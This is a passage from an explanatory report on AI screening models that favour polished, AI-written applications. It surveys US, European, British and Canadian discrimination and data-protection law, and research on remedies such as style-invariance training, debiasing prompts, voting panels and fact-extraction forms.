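Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts could still disagree with the bureau's reading of the statute. Mortgage applicants are also covered by the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. In January 2026 the Court declined to review an appeals court decision that had allowed such claims to proceed in a mortgage discrimination case, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026). The denial left that decision in place but set no precedent.

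The duty to explain a refusal may help borrowers more than either statute's ban on discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. In the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, two models favored formal applications, but their explanations rarely mentioned tone. A lender that passed on such an explanation could be giving the borrower the wrong reason, and the borrower could complain without belonging to any particular group.

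### Universities face less risk over race

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which includes almost every US college. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, not over unintended disparate impact. That left federal agencies to enforce their own regulations against disparate impact, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed those parts of its Title VI rules.

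If a university's essay scorer penalized unassisted writing and this lowered one ethnic group's admission rate, rejected applicants would have no federal race claim unless the university had intended that effect. The same is true when human readers penalize AI writing, even if the penalty falls more heavily on international applicants.

Disability law applies to colleges and could affect their bans on AI. An applicant whose disability makes writing difficult might ask to use software that the college otherwise forbids. The college would have to consider whether it could grant the request and still measure what the essay is meant to measure.

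### States and cities go further

State law now matters more because federal agencies have withdrawn. The National Law Review advises employers that operate in several states to follow the strictest state's law.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them. The employer must notify applicants and publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the audit leaves out age and disability. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few percent.

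Dilution hides the penalty from this kind of audit. The screener in the example above could severely penalize people without AI and still have an impact ratio of 0.92. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, so some employers can decide that it doesn't apply to them. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but enforcement has been weak. The city found one apparent violation among 32 companies, but when the state comptroller's auditors rechecked the same companies, they found at least 17.

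California has had regulations on automated hiring decisions since October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to screening software, require employers to keep the data for four years, and treat an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, as relevant evidence. Those records could make it possible to rewrite a rejected application in better prose and run it through the same screener again.

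Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and has required them to tell applicants when they use it. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. AI-style prose might serve as a similar proxy if one group used chatbots much more than another, but the law doesn't mention writing style.

New Jersey adopted detailed rules in December 2025 on disparate impact in employment, housing, lending and places open to the public. The rules specifically address automated tools. A New Jersey borrower may therefore have a claim under state law that is no longer available under the federal credit rule.

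Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026 amid disputes over rewriting it, and a federal executive order on AI singled it out for criticism in December 2025. The 2024 text is therefore a poor guide to Colorado employers' current duties to applicants. Connecticut's SB 5, effective since October 2026, is narrower. Mills reports that it stops employers from defending against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI.

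All these laws still depend on traditional protected traits. They make it easier to find out how a screener treats women or Black applicants, but not how it treats people who write without AI.

### Europe and Britain

European Union law calls the equivalent doctrine indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In employment, the protected traits are sex, race or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. EU law has no four-fifths guideline, so a court can accept a smaller disparity as evidence if it is persistent. Age claims are also more promising than in the United States, because EU law clearly covers job applicants and employers must justify the practice under the same test as for other traits such as disability.

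Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses a similar test. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a test required for promotion at much lower rates than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they did not have to explain the gap. An applicant could therefore bring a claim over an opaque screener without first proving that it rewarded polish, as long as it disadvantaged a protected group. The employer could still defeat an individual claim by showing that the person had failed for some other reason.

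A claim under the EU's data protection law doesn't require a protected trait. The law generally gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover an employer whose recruiters read only the applications that an automated screener ranks highly. Where the law permits an automated decision, applicants can often demand that a person review it, which would help someone whose application went unread because of a plain letter.

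The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications, decide on admission to education or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Systems that assess research grant applications aren't on the list. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, keep technical records, and allow for human oversight. Employers that use such a system must tell applicants. The Act doesn't mention a preference for AI-written text, so a provider might test only for traits that discrimination law already covers.

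These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027, at the latest, because the technical standards weren't ready. The high-risk rules may not protect applicants before then.

### Where the law protects poor people

Some jurisdictions prohibit discrimination based on economic position. Quebec's human rights charter lists "social condition", which its tribunals connect to a person's income, occupation and education. New Brunswick protects members of socially identifiable groups that are disadvantaged because of their source of income, occupation or level of education. Since 2016, France has barred discrimination based on a person's particular vulnerability due to their economic situation, if that vulnerability is apparent or known to whoever discriminates.

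The Canadian wording fits this penalty better than the French. An employer that reads only a letter and a work history may not know that an applicant is poor, so a French claim could fail. In New Brunswick, an applicant might argue that a screener that rewards polished writing disadvantages people with little education, whether or not they have AI. This argument has some support from research on admissions essays, in which AI-written essays were more like those of applicants with college-educated parents than those of other applicants.

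Dilution would also weaken an argument based on income alone. At the rates of chatbot use Pew found among upper-income and lower-income adults, the selection rates in the example would be 20.9% and 18.7%. Their ratio is 0.89, above the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.8, so even a US law that protected poor people would often fail to flag the penalty if it relied on that guideline.

A duty in British law, in force in Scotland and Wales, requires public bodies to consider socioeconomic disadvantage when they make strategic decisions. The duty gives a rejected applicant no right to sue, but it might lead a public employer there to test a screener before buying it.

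### Should the law protect people without AI tools?

Legislators could close the gap by making access to AI writing tools a protected characteristic. A court would then compare the 15% and 24% selection rates directly, instead of looking for a difference between the average rates for men and women. Such a law would be close to the purpose of *Griggs*, which was to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment. Applicants also can do little to protect themselves, because they rarely know whether a model will read their application or what it scores highly.

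But discrimination law mostly protects traits that people can't change or shouldn't have to change to get a job. Most applicants could start using a free chatbot in a few minutes. Many of the rest aren't interested, and it isn't obvious that an employer owes them the same protection as someone rejected for being Black or disabled. People who can't use a chatbot because of a disability already have a claim.

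The right would also be awkward to enforce. An employer would have to ask each applicant how they had written their application, and some readers would hold the answer against people who had used AI. A court would have to decide whether an applicant with a small local model had no tool, a weak tool or an adequate one. Employers with a good reason to judge writing would face lawsuits too, although a job-relatedness defense could protect them.

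A duty to test the screener would avoid most of these problems. New York City could require auditors to run a paired test alongside the usual comparison of demographic groups and publish both results. The test would measure the penalty without anyone having to reveal whether they used AI, and a vendor could do much of the work once for many employers. It would also cover people who avoid AI by choice, without making them a protected group. A published result wouldn't compensate anyone who lost an interview, and New York's experience suggests that many employers would ignore the duty unless the city checked. Still, employers who complied would learn of a defect they currently have little legal reason to look for.

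## Should screening models be trained to ignore polish?

Training screening models to ignore polish is probably worthwhile for jobs that involve little writing, as long as the models can still distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. But nobody seems to have published a test of this on a hiring screener. Several easier remedies reduce models' measured preference for AI-written text, though this doesn't always improve their judgments. Many employers could avoid most of the problem by asking applicants for facts instead of prose.

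### How the training works

A screener has style invariance if it gives the same score to two texts that state the same facts in different styles. Developers can train for this by changing the loss, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The usual loss measures how far the screener's scores are from the ones the developer wants it to learn, such as past recruiters' ratings. The developer adds a second term:

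loss = usual loss + λ(*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′))²

Here *x* is an application, *x*′ is the same application reworded, *s* is the screener's score, and λ is a number the developer chooses. The new term is zero when both versions get the same score and grows with the square of the gap between their scores, so a gap of eight points adds 64 times as much to the loss as a gap of one point.

Suppose past recruiters would have rated the warehouse worker's plain application at 62 and the AI-written version at 70, and the usual loss adds up the squared errors on the two. Without the new term, the screener does best by learning exactly those scores. With it, the loss is smallest when

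gap = 8 / (1 + 2λ)

| λ | Plain version | AI-written version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 70 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 68 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 1 |

If the pass mark is 65, only the AI-written version passes at first, and both pass when λ is 3.5. If the pass mark is 68, neither passes when λ is 3.5, so the AI user loses an interview and the plain writer still doesn't get one. The training makes their treatment more equal, but it doesn't guarantee the plain writer an interview.

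A screener could also make the new term zero by giving every applicant a score of 66. The usual loss discourages this, because recruiters gave applicants different ratings. But no model separates wording from facts perfectly, so if a developer sets λ too high, the screener may miss some real differences between applicants.

Language models usually write their scores as text, which makes the gap awkward to calculate during training. The developer can instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model has a 40% chance of writing 60 and a 60% chance of writing 70, its score counts as 66. This remedy requires retraining the model, so it suits vendors and very large employers better than a small firm that pastes résumés into a chatbot.

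### What retraining has achieved so far

The closest experiments involve models that judge answers to questions. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two answers when the worse one had an appealing but misleading feature, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. This differs from style invariance, which requires equal scores for equal facts, but it has the same purpose. Zhou's team report that the training reduced bias and largely preserved the judges' general ability.

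They also measured how often 18 existing judges switched away from a correct choice once the pair contained a misleading cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 10% of the time. Four models that developers had specially trained as judges did so 24% to 42% of the time, so ordinary training as a judge doesn't remove these biases and may add to them, although these four models were also much smaller. Without misleading cues, two of the scoring models each chose the better answer about 83% of the time. With the cues, one switched away from 23% of its correct choices and the other from only 11%. A developer may therefore be able to make a screener less sensitive to style without making it less accurate.

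*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies for self-preference in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had to choose between its own news summaries and another model's. Retraining corrected 49% of the cases where the model had wrongly chosen its own summary, but also changed about one in ten of its correct choices. A prompt warning the model about self-preference corrected none. The researchers also tried steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. The best of these corrected 97% of the wrong choices, but they also overturned 47% to 93% of the cases where the model's own summary was better.

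*Beyond the Surface* trained two models on the same set of conversations, and Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score fell from 10.5% to 2.1%. This training may do little for someone who writes without AI, because two models that write and judge more alike could still both prefer AI-written text.

### Telling the screener to disregard authorship

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang told screening models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and to "focus only on the quality of the content". GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 61%, DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 60%, and LLaMA 3.3-70B's from 79% to 30%. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o would choose its own summary over an equally good human-written one about 80% of the time.

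The instruction may target the wrong cause. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found almost no extra preference for a model's own writing, so a screener may be responding to style without identifying the author. An employer might do better to name the qualities that shouldn't count, such as fluency and a confident tone.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested warnings of this kind on questions with known answers. They gave wrong answers features such as assertive phrasing, professional formatting or invented citations, and made the correct answers plainer. A warning about citations raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 79% to 91%. Warnings about assertive phrasing helped the other two models, but warnings about formatting made all three slightly less accurate.

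Asking the model to check its first decision for a named bias worked better on formatting and assertive phrasing, improving accuracy in all three models. Gemma 4's accuracy on formatting, for example, rose from 91% to 96%. Yin and colleagues counted correct answers, so these gains can't come from the judge becoming more random. But a résumé has no correct score, and polish in a real application usually isn't attached to a false statement.

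Other studies change how the screener reaches its decision. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models chose neatly formatted answers 73% to 97% of the time, while people chose them 57% of the time. Having a model reason before its verdict reduced this bias, for instance from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that reasoning first sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

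Yang's team had more success asking a model to pick the better answer on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and depth, and then choosing the answer that won on most of them. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models, which remained good at spotting clearly better answers. The team deliberately subtracted general style preferences from their measure, so the result doesn't show that unassisted writing would fare any better. An employer could adapt the method by asking the model about each required qualification separately and not asking about clarity.

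Employers that ask applicants to disclose AI use should keep the answer away from the screener. Pagan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a label naming the supposed author changed models' preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who wrote the text.

### Why a voting panel can look fairer than it is

Xu's team also combined each large model with two small ones, LLaMA 3.2-1B and LLaMA 3.2-3B, and took the majority vote. GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 30%, a much better score than prompting produced. The small models had shown almost no preference between AI-written and human-written summaries, but they would also show none if they chose at random, so the lower bias doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

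Suppose both small models flip coins, and the large model chooses the AI-written version with probability *p*. There is a one-in-four chance that both coins favor the AI-written version, which then wins whatever the large model thinks. There is a one-in-two chance that the coins disagree, which leaves the decision to the large model. The panel therefore chooses the AI-written version with probability

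¼ + *p*/2

For GPT-4o, *p* is 91%, so the panel would choose the AI-written version 70.5% of the time and the human-written one 29.5% of the time. The bias is the difference, 41%, which is half the original 82%.

The coins would weaken good judgment just as much. If the large model picked the better qualified of two applicants 91% of the time, the panel would pick that applicant only 70.5% of the time.

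| Large model | Bias alone | Expected with two coin flips | Reported for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 41% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 40% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 36% | 29% |

The reported figures are lower than coin flips would produce, but this doesn't prove that the small models judged the résumés well. Two independent coin flips match half the time. If the small models had no preference but agreed with each other 63% of the time, they would outvote GPT-4o often enough to reduce its bias to 30%. They could easily agree that often if both tended to pick whichever résumé came first.

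One of them seems to have such a habit. Yang and colleagues gave LLaMA 3.2-3B 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and it chose the better one 51 times. When it compared answers of similar quality in both orders, it almost never picked the same answer twice. These were general questions, not résumés, so the model may have done better in Xu's experiment. But *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* doesn't report whether the panels could still identify stronger candidates, and without that an employer can't tell whether a panel is fairer or just noisier.

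A panel of capable models would add less noise. Unfortunately, capable models also tend to prefer AI-written text, so they would often outvote nobody.

### Rewriting every application into one style

An employer could have one model reword every application before the screening model sees it, so that people who refuse to use AI or don't know how would get the same editing as everyone else. In earlier work on models judging answers, putting both answers into one style reduced the models' preference for their own writing by a third to a half.

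*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) shows why training models to ignore polish may have only a limited benefit. Five models judged pairs of answers, including their own, to questions about long passages. Replacing just two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to favor that answer when it was wrong. But this harmful self-preference increased when the judge reworded the competing answer in its own style. Once both answers had the same style, the judge chose the one whose conclusion matched its own.

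A screener comparing two strangers' letters has no answer of its own to favor, so rewording the letters probably wouldn't backfire in the same way. But it wouldn't remove differences in content. If a chatbot put one applicant's most relevant job in the opening sentence and another applicant mentioned theirs in the middle, the reworded letters could keep that difference.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) shows the limit in math grading. Researchers rewrote 72 student answers that a model had graded inaccurately, putting them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The model still graded 88.9% of them inaccurately, so untidy presentation wasn't the main reason for its mistakes. A screening model might likewise misjudge an applicant who explains a career in an unusual order, even after the grammar is fixed.

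Rewording can also erase meaning. Suppose the warehouse worker writes, "I left to look after my brother, and when he was better the manager asked me to come back." A model might shorten this to "returned to the role after a career break", which removes the reason for the gap and the evidence that the manager valued the worker. The employer should keep the original for anyone who reviews the decision, and ideally let applicants correct the reworded version.

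### Extracting the facts before scoring

A more thorough approach is to stop scoring the prose. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that matter in an application to a master's program, such as coursework, grades and work experience. A language model filled in the list for each of 1,112 applicants. A separate statistical model then predicted admissions scores from the completed lists, without using the original text.

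To test this, the researchers artificially biased the training scores, raising men's and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average on a scale from 4 to 20. At the highest level of bias, a model that used the usual numerical summary of the full text ranked almost no women in its top 20%. The model that used the list showed virtually no bias when the researchers switched the gender cues in an application. It also selected the strongest class, judged by the unaltered scores.

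Deleting names, pronouns and other gender cues from the text hid gender less effectively than using the list. A model could still tell men from women with an AUC of 81% from the edited text, compared with 62% from the list and 50% from guessing. Polish would probably be harder to delete than gender, since it affects nearly every sentence.

Isley's team derive a formula that shows why the list helps. If past readers gave one group a fixed bonus, then

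inherited bias = bonus × visibility

Visibility is how much the model's estimate that an applicant belongs to the group changes when someone switches the cues in the application. For gender, it was 0.91 in the full text. If past recruiters gave polished applications two extra points and polish was equally visible, the formula implies that the screener would add about 1.8 points for polish. If the list reduced visibility to 0.1, the screener would add 0.2 points.

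Isley and colleagues tested the method on gender, not on polish, and the language model that fills in the list could itself favor good prose. "How many people did the applicant train?" leaves much less room for that than "How strong is the applicant's leadership?" Biased ratings can also distort the weight of legitimate items. When the researchers simulated past readers who favored economics, business and engineering majors, the quality of the selected class fell despite the list. Similarly, if recruiters had favored polished applications, and the people who wrote them tended to have degrees, a screener could learn to overvalue degrees.

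### The case for training, and the objections

Training has some advantages over the lighter remedies. The model scores the original application, so no information is lost by rewriting it or reducing it to a list. The employer doesn't need to know who used AI. A vendor can do the work once for thousands of employers, and applicants who have never heard of the problem benefit as much as those who have. If the training works, applicants also have less reason to worry about which chatbot's writing the employer's model scores highest.

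Some employers need good writers, for example when hiring a press officer, and a screener that ignores prose can't identify them. These employers could score experience with a model that ignores style and judge writing separately, using a sample that every applicant writes under the same conditions. A single score for both wouldn't show whether an applicant lost points for inexperience or for awkward writing.

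When AI rewrites text, it often changes content along with style. If the training pairs include cases where "taught the new people" became "led the training program", the screener learns to ignore a real difference in responsibility. Zhou and colleagues had a second model check their rewritten pairs, and for the seven biases related to wording it rejected between 103 and 209 of every 500. Some of the rejected pairs were probably fine, because the checking model's judgment may have differed from the original human one. Still, developers should check automatic rewrites before training on them. They can also add pairs in which one qualification differs, and train the screener to keep their scores apart.

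A model trained to ignore the polish of current writing tools may still respond to the polish of new ones. Yin's team tested a small model trained to detect four kinds of bias in a judge's decisions. On three kinds it hadn't seen, its feedback made the judge less accurate in five of nine cases, though never by more than three percentage points. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes a system trained to separate a text's content from its style. It didn't work very well, because the "style" it learned was mostly grammatical structure. A screener trained on grammar corrections might likewise keep rewarding a confident tone.

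Developers can reduce this risk by training on rewrites from several chatbots and human editors, in different layouts, and then testing the screening model on rewrites from at least one chatbot left out of training. They can't eliminate it, because applicants will use chatbots that don't exist yet, so employers still need to repeat the paired test.

Finally, a remedy could go too far and punish AI users, as the admissions officers in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* seem to have done. The squared term doesn't encourage this, since it penalizes a gap in either direction, but a prompt that warns a screener about AI writing might. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' answers over its own equally good ones, and suggest that it may be overcorrecting. An audit should report both the size of the gap and which version benefited.

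Even a screening model that ignored polish completely wouldn't help applicants whose writing leaves out or obscures important facts, so people who see AI mainly as a source of help would reasonably object.

### Changing what applicants submit

Free writing tools would help some of those people. An employer could put a writing assistant in its application form, so that everyone had the same one and nobody had to find or pay for it. But in Pew's survey, most adults who didn't use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, and they might ignore the employer's assistant too. The employer would also receive more letters that sound alike and reveal less about each applicant's effort. Free tools therefore work best when the employer uses the letter only to collect facts.

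In that case a short form is usually simpler. A warehouse could ask how many months the applicant has driven a forklift, which certificates they hold, how many people they have trained, and who can confirm it. These questions leave little room for polish, prompt people to mention facts they might have forgotten, and require no technical skill from the employer. Applicants can lie on a form, as they can in a letter. The form can also miss unusual experience, so it should include one open question whose answer a person reads.

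Work samples are closer to the job. An employer can ask a forklift driver to move a pallet, or a web developer to fix a small fault in a page. These tests cost too much to give to every applicant, and long unpaid tasks are hardest on people who already have a job or children to look after. An employer can use the application form to choose a smaller group to test, keep the task short, and pay applicants for anything longer.

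Supervised writing suits gatekeepers that want to know how someone writes without help. A university could replace one of its essays with 30 minutes of supervised writing on a question that applicants see only when they begin. This removes the advantage of having a paid editor or a chatbot. But it favors people who write quickly and calmly, so applicants with disabilities may need more time or different equipment, and the university has to provide a place to take the test.

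### Which remedy suits which gatekeeper

| Gatekeeper | Best starting point | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor or large employer filling jobs that need little writing | Extract facts before scoring, and train for style invariance if a gap remains | Reworded applications pass as often as the originals, and better-qualified applicants still score higher |
| Small employer | Short factual form | Two people using the form's answers usually choose the same applicants |
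| Employer hiring writers | Supervised sample, with AI if the job uses it | Scores on the sample predict later ratings of the employee's work |
| University that wants applicants' own words | Supervised writing, read by people | Scores predict grades in courses that require writing |
| Research funder | Extract facts about the plan, and have people check every proposed rejection | Reworded proposals face rejection as often as the originals, and full review of a random sample of rejects finds few good ones |
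| Lender reading hardship letters | Questions about what happened, when, and how long it will last | Borrowers with the same circumstances get the same decision however they describe them |

An employer that relies on a prompt or a panel should also check that the change doesn't just add noise to the scores. It can measure two score gaps before and after the change, one between plain and polished versions of an application and the other between a complete application and one with a required qualification removed. Suppose the first gap is eight points and the second is four. A remedy that only adds noise might halve both, so polish would still count twice as much as the qualification. A remedy that works might reduce the first gap to one point and leave the second at four.

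US employers have a legal reason to keep these results, because an applicant who proves a disparate impact can argue that the employer refused an equally effective alternative. Employers should run the tests on applications not used to develop the remedy, with at least one new chatbot and one human editor. If the gap for polish stays large compared with the gap for a qualification, the employer should give the screener only the answers from a form instead of prose.
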